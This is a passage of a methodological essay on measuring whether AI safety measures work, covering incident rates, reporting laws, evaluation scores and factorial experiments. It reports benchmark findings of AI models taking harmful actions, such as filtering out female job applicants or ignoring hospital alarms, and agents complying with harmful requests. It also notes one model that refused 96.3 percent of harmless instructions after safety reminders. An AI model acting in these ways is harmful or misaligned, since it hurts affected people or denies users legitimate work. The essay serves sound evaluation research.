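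Usage raises the same problem. Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to add moderate computing costs. If blocked users leave, the measure itself changes the number and mix of conversations. Controlling for usage would then remove part of the measure's effect, while leaving it out would mix that effect with ordinary growth in usage.

### What such a regression could still describe

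No published study appears to have regressed outcomes on several safety measures across AI developers. The closest is *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which uses reports of self-driving car incidents to compare the average level of risk in the six months before and after each of 17 events, without a control group.

Two of those events happened in the same month, so the study cannot separate their effects. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and Uber suspended its tests. Both events get an estimate of −0.68 standard deviations because both estimates use the same months of data. The study labels each event a "mitigation", although the first was a fatal crash. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero (adjusted p-value 0.705).

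Other recent papers that use incident data make more cautious claims. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) codes 1,331 incidents involving children by type of harm and main cause, and reports only associations. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) looks for an association between internal monitoring and compliance in a sample limited to publicly visible failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares incidents with usage over three years and calls the exercise "descriptive rather than inferential".

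A regression across developers could be similarly useful. The adoption table is worth building on its own, because it shows which measures nobody has used separately and which dates are missing. The fitted model can summarize how failures changed at companies that adopted a measure, relative to the rest. An unexpected result, such as failures rising after several companies install the same filter, would be a reason to ask those companies what happened.

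An insurer might use the coefficients to predict incidents. If companies with monitors reliably have fewer incidents, the insurer does not need to know whether the monitors prevent them. This works only while companies keep choosing monitors for the same reasons. Once a law requires every company to have a monitor, having one no longer indicates that a company is careful, and the old coefficient may predict badly.

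Even for description, I would prefer the raw changes at each developer to the coefficients. With three companies and four quarters, all 12 failure rates fit in a small table. The coefficient on the biological safeguards would reduce them to one number that gives no weight to Anthropic's last two quarters and subtracts the effect of age estimation at Google.

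## What incident counts and evaluation scores can measure

The examples so far used the number of failures in 1,000 test conversations as the outcome and assumed that every developer counted failures in the same way. Real records include incident reports, which describe harm that happened while people were using a system, and evaluation scores, which come from deliberate tests. Both can change when safety does not, and a regression may attribute the change to whichever safety measure a developer adopted at the time.

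### Counts, rates and exposure

An incident count is the number of incidents in a period. Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred, such as the number of conversations or the hours of work by AI agents. The incident rate is the count divided by the exposure. Suppose a developer has 10 incidents in 1 million conversations one year and 20 in 4 million the next. The count doubles even though the rate falls from 10 per million conversations to 5 per million.

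Public records contain only the incidents that someone noticed and reported, so

recorded incidents = rate × exposure × share recorded.

Taking logarithms turns the product of the incident rate, usage, and the share of incidents recorded into a sum. A difference-in-differences estimate based on the log of recorded incidents therefore adds together the differences between the adopter and the control in how each of these three factors changed, but only the difference for the incident rate provides information about safety.

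Self-driving cars are a rare case with a good measure of exposure, because California requires companies testing them to report mileage and collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* combines the mileage with media-reported incidents from the public AI Incident Database. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat while the rate per mile trended down. The paper attributes the number of incidents to more driving rather than worse safety. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the incidents come from several states while the mileage is only from California.

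The unit of exposure can also determine whether an incident rate rises or falls. Suppose a developer has 20 incidents in 1 million sessions that last six minutes on average. It then launches an agent, and the next 1 million sessions average 30 minutes and produce 30 incidents. The rate per session rises by half, but the rate per 1,000 hours falls from 0.2 to 0.06. An analyst would use the rate per session to estimate the risk of starting a session and the hourly rate to estimate the risk of an hour of agent work.

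### Levels or logarithms

Parallel trends can hold for the logarithm of an outcome but fail for the outcome itself, as the example of falling failure rates showed. Trends in incident counts can differ greatly even when the trends in their logarithms are parallel, because some developers are much larger than others.

Suppose usage doubles at two developers and nothing else changes. Incidents go from 10 to 20 at the small one and from 40 to 80 at the large one. If the large developer happened to adopt a useless measure in between, the estimate in levels is

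(80 − 40) − (20 − 10) = +30,

and the estimate in logarithms is

(ln 80 − ln 40) − (ln 20 − ln 10) = ln 2 − ln 2 = 0.

If the small developer had adopted the measure instead, the estimate in levels would be −30, so the same ineffective measure would seem to cause or prevent 30 incidents depending on which developer adopted it.

Dividing by exposure solves the problem here, because neither developer's rate changed. But the analyst still has to choose between comparing rates and comparing their logarithms. If general progress halves the rate everywhere, from 40 per million to 20 at one developer and from 10 to 5 at another, the logarithms move in parallel but the rates fall by different amounts. The rates themselves move in parallel when a background change adds the same amount everywhere, such as a new kind of attack that causes five more incidents per million at each developer. The analyst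 should judge which kind of change is more likely before seeing which scale gives the nicer result.

Logarithms also fail when a count is zero, which is common. In the database's record of self-driving cars, 57 percent of months have no incidents. Poisson regression avoids this by modeling the expected count:

expected incidents = exposureᵢₜ × exp(αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ).

The count model assumes that, without the measure, expected counts per unit of exposure would have changed by the same ratio at every developer. It still has only one β, so it doesn't account for effects that vary between developers or over time.

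### When better detection looks like more harm

Suppose a new monitor cuts a developer's true incidents from 100 to 60 and raises the share that the developer detects from 20 percent to 50 percent. Recorded incidents rise from 20 to 30, a 50 percent increase, even though true incidents fell by 40 percent. Recorded incidents would have fallen only if the detected share had stayed below a third.

Poor detection distorts the estimated effect less when the detection rate is constant. If the developer had kept detecting 20 percent of incidents, its recorded incidents would have fallen from 20 to 12. This 40 percent reduction is correct, but the recorded count would have fallen by only 8, although the monitor prevented 40 incidents.

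Many safety measures can both prevent harm and add to the incident count. For example, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how developers screen requests and answers in real time, run slower checks on flagged conversations, and review logs periodically. A new monitor may also find many incidents that existing monitors miss. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

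One remedy is to count incidents through a channel that the measure does not affect. If users report a fifth of all incidents both before and after the monitor arrives, their reports fall from 20 to 12, which is the same 40 percent drop as in actual incidents. With two independent channels, an analyst can also estimate the true total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of incidents that appear in both, a method ecologists use to count animals.

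| | Monitor finds | Users report | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 20 | 4 | 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100 |
| After | 30 | 12 | 6 | 30 × 12 ÷ 6 = 60 |

The channels are unlikely to be fully independent. Serious incidents probably have a better chance of appearing in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

News coverage can distort a record in the same way. In October 2023 the self-driving company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California's official record fell to almost zero, but industry incidents in the media-based database rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the following six months. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* attributes the rise to a spike in coverage. An analyst with only the media-based data could wrongly conclude that the suspension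 led to more incidents.

### Laws that change what developers report

New reporting laws cover only some developers, so they can raise recorded incident counts for only part of a panel. The table uses Kodama and Chen's summary for the Californian and European rules, and the New York State Legislature's text for New York's law.

| Rule | Who has to report | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
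| California, SB 53 | developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or have begun to | critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | developers above the same training threshold whose models have a link to New York | critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
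| EU Code of Practice | companies that signed the code | serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Smaller developers also have less reason to look hard for incidents. Both states require developers to report incidents whatever their revenue, but only those with revenue above $500 million face fines for failing to report. It also isn't always clear which companies the laws cover. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), the only publicly known frontier developers under California's law in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one.

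The rules also define incidents differently. California and New York limit critical safety incidents to catastrophic harm, certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, and death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model. If a chatbot's bad medical advice contributed to one person's death, that could be a serious incident under the European code but would normally fall outside the two states' definitions.

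The European code may therefore affect ordinary incident records more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that signatories must search media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents and give users a clear way to report them. Suppose two developers each have 40 such incidents a quarter and record 10. One then signs the code, searches harder and records 30. If it also installs a filter that has no effect that quarter, the difference-in-differences estimate of the filter's effect would be 20 additional incidents.

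Reporting deadlines can move an incident from one period to another. If a developer discovers an incident on December 20, a 72-hour rule puts the report in December, while a 15-day rule allows it to wait until January 4. An analyst should therefore use the date of the incident rather than the date of the report. Using incident dates makes the latest periods look too safe, however, because some of their incidents have not been reported yet. Self-driving car incidents took a mean of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database, so an analyst would have to drop the last few quarters or adjust them for missing reports.

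The laws will not give outsiders incident counts for each developer. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), California will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, once a year from 2027. New York will do the same from 2028, and it exempts the individual reports from public-records requests. Only a regulator could therefore estimate effects from the individual reports.

Voluntary reports name the developer, but companies choose how often to publish them. A late 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute listed eight reports by OpenAI on malicious uses of its models since February 2024, two by Anthropic, one by Google, and none by Meta or xAI on their AI models. Counting the cases in these reports would make OpenAI's models look the most misused and Meta's and xAI's the least, though the companies may differ mainly in how much they disclose.

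### What the public databases contain

The best-known public collections of AI incidents differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, reviews them before publication, and includes alleged harm and near misses. The OECD's incident monitor finds its cases in reputable news media and counts only harm that occurred. A filter that turned serious accidents into near misses would lower the OECD's count but might leave the AI Incident Database's unchanged.

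The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause, type of harm and severity. The team has spot-checked these labels but has not yet finished validating them systematically. Because the tracker and the database share the same reports, agreement between them is not extra evidence that incidents have risen or fallen.

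Analysts also have to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a failure that recurs, or a model that harms many people, could count as one incident or thousands. The AI Incident Database has 565 media reports on 75 self-driving incidents. Counting reports instead of incidents would give the most weight to the incidents that got the most press coverage.

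*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) quotes figures from Stanford's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It interprets the rise as a widening gap between how fast AI is deployed and the capacity to check its safety. But the totals would have risen by the same amount if the number of incidents per use had stayed constant while usage grew 2.4-fold.

Dividing incident data by developer leaves very small counts. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) tried to match 1,130 incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database up to December 2024 to a list of 264 AI vendors. They matched 320 incidents to 47 vendors, or about seven each. Even if all 320 had happened in the five years from 2020 to 2024, a quarterly panel would average only about a third of an incident per quarter for each of those 47 vendors. The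 other 217 vendors would have zeros throughout. Most safety measures also target only one kind of harm, so the relevant counts would be smaller still.

The database's count of self-driving car incidents did not rise and fall with the true number. If it had, it could still have been useful despite being incomplete. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares the database with California's mandatory collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The database has at most four incidents a month, while the state has up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series is 0.123, and it is not statistically significant even when one series is shifted by up to six months. The two series do not cover quite the same events, since the database includes other states and cases without a collision, but most comparisons an analyst would want to make with the database have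 the same problem.

### Before and after 17 events

The paper uses this thin record to compare the six months before and after each of 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. It applies a t-test to each change in the count and adjusts the p-values for the number of tests. None of the changes is statistically significant. Nine events were expected to raise the count and eight to lower it, but the count moved in the expected direction after only six.

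These results do not show that the regulations and company decisions had no effect, because the tests could hardly have detected one. The monthly count has a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. Suppose six ordinary months are followed by six months without a single incident. The t-statistic would be

0.62 ÷ √(0.75 ÷ 6) ≈ 1.75,

whereas a single test at the 5 percent level needs 2.23, and the adjustment for 17 tests raises the bar further. A measure that ended all incidents would typically have failed the test.

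Overlapping windows cause another problem. A fatal Tesla crash occurred in May 2016, and the first federal policy on automated vehicles came out that September. The count rose by 0.84 standard deviations after the crash and fell by 1.17 after the policy. But the months between them count as both "after" the crash and "before" the policy, so part of the policy's apparent benefit may be a return to normal, as with any measure adopted after incidents. The estimate for the second version of the policy, a year later, is +1.97.

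The paper reports one significant fall in its separate analysis of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). Incidents fell by 1.78 standard deviations around an August 2020 TikTok policy (adjusted p = 0.002), after adjustment for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software. The paper concludes that the policy reduced risk, but this comparison also has no control group. The counts are also small. Before deepfake tools became widely available, the database recorded only about 0.2 incidents a month, and at that rate the year around the policy would contain two or three.

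Neither analysis can show that a safety measure caused a change. Their estimates describe how reporting changed around a date, which might help an expert decide what to investigate. To estimate a regulation's effect, a researcher would need mileage data for the whole period and a comparison group that the regulation did not cover.

### Evaluation scores that are not comparable

Evaluations avoid some of these problems. Every model can answer the same number of prompts, so exposure is fixed. The tester can also check every answer, so detection does not depend on users or journalists. These advantages last only as long as the test stays the same.

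Suppose a model fails 2 percent of easy prompts and 20 percent of hard ones. On a test with 500 of each, it fails 110 of the 1,000 prompts. If the developer changes the test to 200 easy prompts and 800 hard ones, the same model fails 164. If every developer makes this change in the same quarter, the period constant absorbs the average increase in failures, but not the extra increase at developers whose models fail hard prompts most often. If only one developer makes it, the regression counts the 54 additional failures as a real deterioration in the model.

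Developers that run their own tests may also differ in the instructions they give the model and in what they count as a failure. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the instructions can matter. The study gave 30 models office tools and 108 clearly unethical requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. It repeated each request in five languages, under two sets of instructions, and with either no social pressure or one of five kinds, for 6,480 trials per model. The models took harmful actions in 2.76 percent of trials when instructed to refuse unethical requests, and in 13.64 percent when given neutral instructions. Two developers with equally safe models could therefore publish scores that differ by a factor of about five.

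The definition of failure can even reverse a ranking:

| Model | Made a tool call that could change something | Took a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.05% | 0.88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.50% | 1.50% |

Counting tool calls can overstate harm because some calls are harmless or even protective, such as reporting the request to a compliance department. The Qwen model looks more than three times as bad as GPT-4.1 by this count, but it did better when a second language model judged which actions were harmful.

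A developer's constant can absorb a lasting difference between its test and other developers' tests, but only if the outcome is measured on the right scale. If the developer's test always adds 20 failures per 1,000, the constant removes the difference when the outcome is the failure rate itself. If the test always doubles the failure rate, the constant removes the difference only when the outcome is the logarithm of that rate.

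### Scores at the floor or ceiling

If a model never fails a test, the test cannot show the benefit of a further safeguard. A developer with zero failures is also a poor control. Suppose general progress halves failures everywhere, so that an adopter's failures fall from 12 to 6 while the control's stay at 0. The estimated effect of the safety measure is −6, even though the measure did nothing. A model that already fails every prompt cannot score any worse, so the test cannot detect a weakening of its safeguards.

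Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions in Lumen-bench. If the 6,480 trials were independent, we could be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.05 percent. But the trials are variations on only 108 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent observation, the bound is about 2.8 percent.

These three models also dropped out of one of the analyses. Bonás and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with a constant for each model:

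log odds of a harmful action = αᵢ + β × (neutral instructions) + terms for language, pressure and type of request.

For a model with no harmful actions, the fit keeps improving as αᵢ falls, so αᵢ has no finite estimate. The predicted probability approaches zero under both sets of instructions whatever the value of β, so the model provides no information about β. Bonás and colleagues therefore left out the three models with no harmful actions, reducing the data from 194,368 observations to 174,928. In the remaining 27 models, neutral instructions multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 11.47, with a 95 percent interval from 6.54 to 20.10.

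This estimate is reasonable for models that sometimes fail, but it does not describe all 30 models. A linear regression would keep the three excluded models and count their change as zero. Neutral instructions add about 10.9 percentage points to the rate of harmful actions across all 30 models, compared with about 12.1 points across the other 27.

In a panel of AI developers, a logistic or Poisson regression with a constant for each developer would drop any developer that had no failures in any period, and these may be the developers with the best safeguards. If a measure eliminated failures at every developer that adopted it, its coefficient would have no finite estimate, and the analyst would see an error message or an implausibly large number.

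### One frozen test on 72 models

Scores from successive models are comparable if the tester keeps the prompts, instructions and grading fixed, and reruns older models if anything has to change. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, ran one fixed test on 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated medical ethics.

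The models violated medical ethics in 54.4 percent of cases on average, with a range from 6.3 to 98.1 percent. Newer models did better:

| Models | Number | Spearman correlation of violation rate with release date |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | −0.612 |
| Proprietary | 26 | −0.403 |
| Open-weight, which anyone can download | 46 | −0.463 |

A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −0.612 means that later models tended to rank lower for violations, but it does not measure how fast the rate fell. The correlation is weaker within the proprietary and open-weight groups, so part of the overall figure probably reflects a change in the mix of models. The median violation rate was 23.7 percent for proprietary models and 72.8 percent for open-weight ones. In a regression on 45 open-weight models, controlling for model size, a release date one standard deviation later was associated with a violation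 rate 13 percentage points lower.

This is good evidence that newer models handle these instructions better, because all the models were given the same test. But it does not show which safety measure was responsible. A later release date can mean better training data, more training against harmful requests, or a model that interprets requests more accurately. The study does not record when developers adopted particular measures, and the improvement was not steady in every family of models. It also tests models outside the products people use, so it would miss safeguards such as age checks.

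A test that never changes also becomes less useful over time. Nakao and Takemoto published their instructions, so future developers could train on them, deliberately or not, and a fall in violations might then reflect familiarity with the test. Keeping some of the prompts secret would reduce this risk. As models improve, more of them will also record no violations, and the test won't be able to measure their further improvement. Replacing it would break the data series unless the tester ran the old and new versions together for a while.

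Nakao and Takemoto did estimate the effect of one measure that they applied themselves. They added reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts for the 17 models with violation rates above 80 percent, and the average violation rate fell by 5.5 points, from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. Because they compared the same models on the same instructions with and without the reminders, this fall is much easier to attribute to the measure than the trend over release dates is. They also gave the models harmless instructions and found a drawback that the violation rate doesn't measure. With the reminders, one small medical model refused 96.3 percent of harmless instructions, up from 7.0 percent.

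## Randomising measures within one developer

Nakao and Takemoto applied only one measure themselves. A developer can test several at once by randomly assigning measures to users, conversations or test tasks. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the comparison does not have to assume parallel trends. A new model or a bad quarter affects every group in the same way.

### The two-by-two experiment

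A factorial experiment with two measures has four groups, or arms: one with neither measure, one with each measure alone, and one with both. Suppose a developer tests a filter and a monitor this way and records these failures per 1,000 conversations:

| | No monitor | Monitor | Effect of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Filter | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Effect of the filter | −8 | −5 | |

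The filter removes eight failures on its own but only five when the monitor is already running. The interaction is the difference between those effects:

(9 − 14) − (12 − 20) = −5 + 8 = +3.

For developers A to D, the interaction coefficient could reflect differences between the developers. Here the four arms contain the same kinds of conversation, so the +3 must come from combining the measures or from chance. Most of it arises because the monitor leaves fewer failures for the filter to remove. The filter removes a similar share of failures in both cases, 40 percent without the monitor and 36 percent with it, so the +3 need not mean that the measures interfere with each other.

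A regression with one indicator for each measure and no interaction estimates the filter's effect as −6.5, the average of −8 and −5. That is the filter's average effect when half of the conversations have the monitor. The relevant effect is −5 for a developer that runs the monitor on every conversation and −8 for one that has no monitor.

Analysts leave out the interaction because the average effect is easier to estimate. If the arms are equally large and equally variable, the standard error is 1.4 times as large for the effect of the filter without the monitor as for the average effect, and twice as large for the interaction. Halving a standard error takes four times as many conversations. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found that 19 of the 27 factorial experiments published in the top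 five economics journals from 2007 to 2017 left out the interactions. Leaving them out makes the usual tests more powerful if the interactions are zero, but otherwise the tests can lead to wrong conclusions about each measure's separate effect.

### How contamination survives random assignment

When two measures cannot run together, such as two versions of the same filter, the developer gives each conversation one version, the other, or neither. It may assign them in different proportions in different strata, such as business and consumer users, or successive weeks of a test. In a regression with an indicator for each version and each stratum, the estimated effect of one version can then be contaminated by the effect of the other, even though assignment within each stratum is random.

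Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár prove this in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*. The coefficient on measure 1 is

β₁ = average of λ₁₁(s)τ₁(s) + average of λ₁₂(s)τ₂(s),

where τ₁(s) and τ₂(s) are the average effects of the two measures in stratum s, and both averages run over everyone in the experiment. The own weights λ₁₁ average one and the contamination weights λ₁₂ average zero, as they do under parallel trends. With random assignment and measures that exclude each other, however, no own weight is negative.

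In the paper's example, two equally large schools randomly assign students to a small class, a class with a teaching aide, or an ordinary class. Small classes have no effect on test scores. The aide raises scores by one point in School 1 and has no effect in School 0.

| | School 0 | School 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a small class | 5% | 45% |
| Students with an aide | 45% | 45% |
| Students with neither | 50% | 10% |
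| Effect of a small class | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of an aide | 0 | 1 |
| Own weight of small classes | 41/106 | 171/106 |
| Contamination weight of the aide | 99/106 | −99/106 |

The weights come from the regression's predictions of who is in a small class. Among students without an aide, 9 percent are in a small class in School 0 and 82 percent in School 1. No student with an aide is in a small class. Having an aide therefore lowers the probability of a small class by 9 percentage points in School 0 and 82 in School 1, but the regression can fit only one figure for both, about 45 points. As a result, it predicts a probability of −20 percent for students with an aide in School 0 and +20 percent in School 1, although the true probability is zero in both.

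The residuals for students with an aide are therefore +0.2 in School 0 and −0.2 in School 1. Multiplying each residual by the share of students with an aide, 0.45, and dividing by the mean squared residual, 0.0964, gives the contamination weights of 99/106 and −99/106. Each school has half of the students, so

β₁ = 0 + 1/2 × (99/106 × 0 − 99/106 × 1) ≈ −0.47.

A researcher would wrongly conclude that small classes lower scores by almost half a point. The regression's coefficient on the aide is only 0.29, so School 1's fitted constant includes much of the aide's effect there. The many students in small classes at School 1 then seem to score low for their school.

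The schools can avoid this by assigning the two treatments independently, so that some students get both. In School 1, 45 percent of the students with an aide would then be in a small class, and so would 45 percent of those without one. In School 0, both figures would be 5 percent. Within each school, having an aide would no longer predict class size, so the contamination weights would be zero and the coefficient on small classes would correctly be zero.

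If a filter and a monitor can run together, the natural design is to assign them independently. However, adding their interaction to the regression means comparing mutually exclusive arms again, so contamination can return if the assignment probabilities differ between strata. Using the same probabilities in every stratum prevents contamination with or without the interaction.

### Three ways to remove the contamination

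If the experiment has already used different probabilities, the analyst can change the estimator. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe three remedies:

- Estimate each measure's effect in every stratum and average the results by stratum size. A regression does this if it includes the product of each measure with each stratum indicator, after subtracting the indicator's mean. The estimates are imprecise if some stratum has very few people in one of the arms, and impossible if it has none.
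- Estimate one measure at a time, dropping everyone who received a different measure. This puts the most weight on the strata where the comparison is most precise, but those strata can differ from one measure to the next, so it is hard to compare the measures.
- Give each stratum the same weight for every measure, chosen so that the comparisons are as precise as possible on average. The measures are then comparable.

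The following table applies them to the two schools, with the common weights treating all comparisons as equally important.

| Method | Small class | Aide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.47 | 0.29 |
| Average over both schools | 0 | 0.50 |
| One measure at a time | 0 | 0.26 |
| Common weights | 0 | 0.63 |

All three remedies correctly estimate the effect of small classes. Their estimates for the aide are also correct, but they differ because they average the effects of 0 and 1 in different proportions. A developer that wants to know the effect on all its users should choose the first remedy, provided every arm is large enough in every stratum.

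The paper's program multe, for R and Stata, estimates the contamination and computes all three alternatives. It can't fix the panel regressions from earlier sections, because the alternatives require that people in the same stratum had some chance of getting different measures. In a panel, each combination of developer and period has one fixed set of measures.

### Nine studies reanalyzed

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues checked how much contamination matters in six randomized experiments and three observational studies of racial disparities. They found statistically significant contamination in two of the observational studies and none of the experiments. The next table shows some of the estimates, with the class-size results in percentile points. The two racial comparisons describe differences between groups, not treatment effects.

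| Estimate | Coefficient | Own part | Contamination | Standard error of the contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small class, Tennessee experiment | 5.357 | 5.202 | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| Teaching aide, Tennessee experiment | 0.177 | 0.360 | −0.183 | 0.149 |
| Black children, study of mental ability | −0.191 | −0.150 | −0.042 | 0.017 |
| Hispanic civilians, study of police force | 0.043 | −0.754 | 0.797 | 0.356 |

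In the police study, a coefficient near zero combines a sizable negative difference with contamination that cancels it.

The two-school example was modelled on Project STAR, the Tennessee experiment. Project STAR's estimates had little contamination, even though the standard deviation of effects across schools was 11.0 points for small classes and 9.1 for aides. Contamination is the standard deviation of the contamination weights multiplied by the standard deviation of the other treatment's effects and by the correlation between those weights and effects. The weights had standard deviations of only 0.14 and 0.11, and the correlations were 0.10 and −0.13. If the same school effects had lined up with the weights in the worst possible way, the contamination in the small-class estimate would have been about 1.7 points.

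Assignment probabilities also varied less in the experiments. For the arm whose probability varied most in each study, the standard deviation was between 0.02 and 0.14 in the five other experiments and between 0.24 and 0.31 in the observational studies. A developer that keeps the share assigned to each measure roughly equal across strata should therefore have little contamination. The absence of significant results is weaker evidence for the smallest experiment, where the check could use only 73 observations.

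### How many conversations a rare harm requires

Random assignment does nothing about the small number of serious incidents. Suppose a measure halves them from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 conversations, and the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. For rare events, the number of conversations needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

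where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. Here that is 7.84 × 0.000015 / 0.000005², or about 4.7 million conversations per arm. The developer would expect only 47 incidents in one arm and 24 in the other, and it would have to find them all. For a fall from 20 to 12 failures per 1,000 test conversations, the same formula gives about 3,900 per arm.

Interactions are much harder to detect. Suppose a second measure also halves incidents and the two together leave a quarter of them, so the four arms have rates of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 per 100,000. The interaction is 0.25 per 100,000, and detecting it takes about 28 million conversations in each arm. On a logarithmic scale there is no interaction, because each measure halves the rate whether or not the other is present.

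These figures are based on the assumption that conversations are independent, which is false if a few users cause many of the incidents. If every user has ten conversations and the correlation between outcomes for the same user is 0.1, the required number of conversations rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 8.9 million per arm.

A developer might try to avoid that drawback by assigning each conversation separately, but a user whom the filter blocks could then open a new conversation and be assigned to the arm without it. Assigning each user to one arm keeps them there across conversations. People can still open a second account or move to another company, so the experiment can overstate how much harm a measure prevents overall.

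### Tests on simulated tasks

Leaving some users without a safeguard that probably works may be unacceptable, especially when the harm is severe. A developer can instead run every combination of measures on simulated tasks, where failures hurt nobody, and choose tasks that produce enough failures to compare the combinations. It can also run the same task under all four combinations, which removes chance differences between groups of tasks.

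Published tests from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design but usually leave out some combinations. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) adds guards to a research agent one after another. With the model o4-mini, the defense success rate rises from 32.41 percent with no guard to 45.06 percent with a guard on the user's input, 48.43 percent with a second guard added on the agent's plan, and 53.73 percent with all the guards. The paper concludes that the input guard contributes most.

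That ranking may depend on the order in which the developer adds the measures, because the first one is credited with the failures that both would catch. In the two-by-two table, a developer that adds the filter first would credit it with catching eight failures and the monitor with three. If it adds the monitor first, it would credit the monitor with six and the filter with five.

Starting with every layer switched on and removing one at a time has the opposite problem. The filter would appear to remove five failures and the monitor three, a total of eight, although together they remove 11. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes such a test for permission checks, validation and confirmation in a business agent, but leaves the full study to future work.

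*GLiGuard* (2026) tests additions to a safety classifier separately on the same prompts. The outcome is an F1 score, which falls when the classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. The average score is 87.0 for the basic classifier, 87.7 when an added check for categories of harm can override it, and 87.2 when the added check is for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). The jailbreak check's average gain is small, but its effect on individual test sets ranges from −2.7 to +2.7 points. A developer that tested only one kind of prompt could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about the check.

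Switching a component off can also change how the rest of a system works. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) disabled parts of two scientific agents and found that they still complied with far more harmful requests than their underlying models did alone. The tools, memory and instructions in these agents depend on one another, so the paper doesn't attribute the increase to any one part. A factorial test has the same difficulty unless each measure can be switched off without rewriting the others.

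Other recent experiments are properly factorial, but vary the situation instead of the safeguards. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) crosses three features of a conversation: one turn or several, a proven or an alternative treatment, and a positive or negative question. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) compares tasks that state a necessary safety check with tasks that leave it unstated, and estimates an interaction specified in advance. It drops GPT 6.1 Sol and GPT 6 Astra because both were near the top of the scale.

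### Randomizing the order of a rollout

A developer that intends to give everyone both measures can still learn from the period when only some users have them. It divides users at random into four groups and follows a schedule like this:

| Group | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | From week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | filter | both |
| 2 | neither | monitor | both |
| 3 | neither | both | both |
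| 4 | neither | neither | both |

Weeks 3 and 4 are a complete factorial experiment, and no group waits more than two weeks longer than another for any measure. The delay is easier to justify when the developer could not have introduced the measures to everyone at once anyway. However, the experiment covers only the first two weeks of each measure's separate effect, which may be too short for a monitor that engineers are still tuning.

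The analyst should compare the groups directly in weeks 3 and 4. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, random timing can remove the negative weights that a fixed-effects regression places on a measure's own effects, but in an event study the effects at different lengths of exposure can still contaminate one another.

When a company releases a feature in stages without randomising the order, researchers lose the chance to compare randomly assigned groups. In 2023 the petition website Change.org introduced a tool that drafts petitions with AI, and the United States, Britain and Canada had full access ten weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the countries using difference-in-differences. Access added about 55 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words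 long, while the share of petitions reaching ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.55 to 7.74).

The study supports the comparison well. Trends in Australia and the other countries were parallel before the tool arrived and again after everyone had it, and adding New Zealand and India as controls gave consistent results. But the main comparison has only one control country, so anything that changed petitions in Australia during those ten weeks would affect the estimate, and having more petitions would not fix this. The tool probably made petitions longer, since the jump in length was large and the tool writes long drafts. The fall in signatures is smaller and more open to other explanations.

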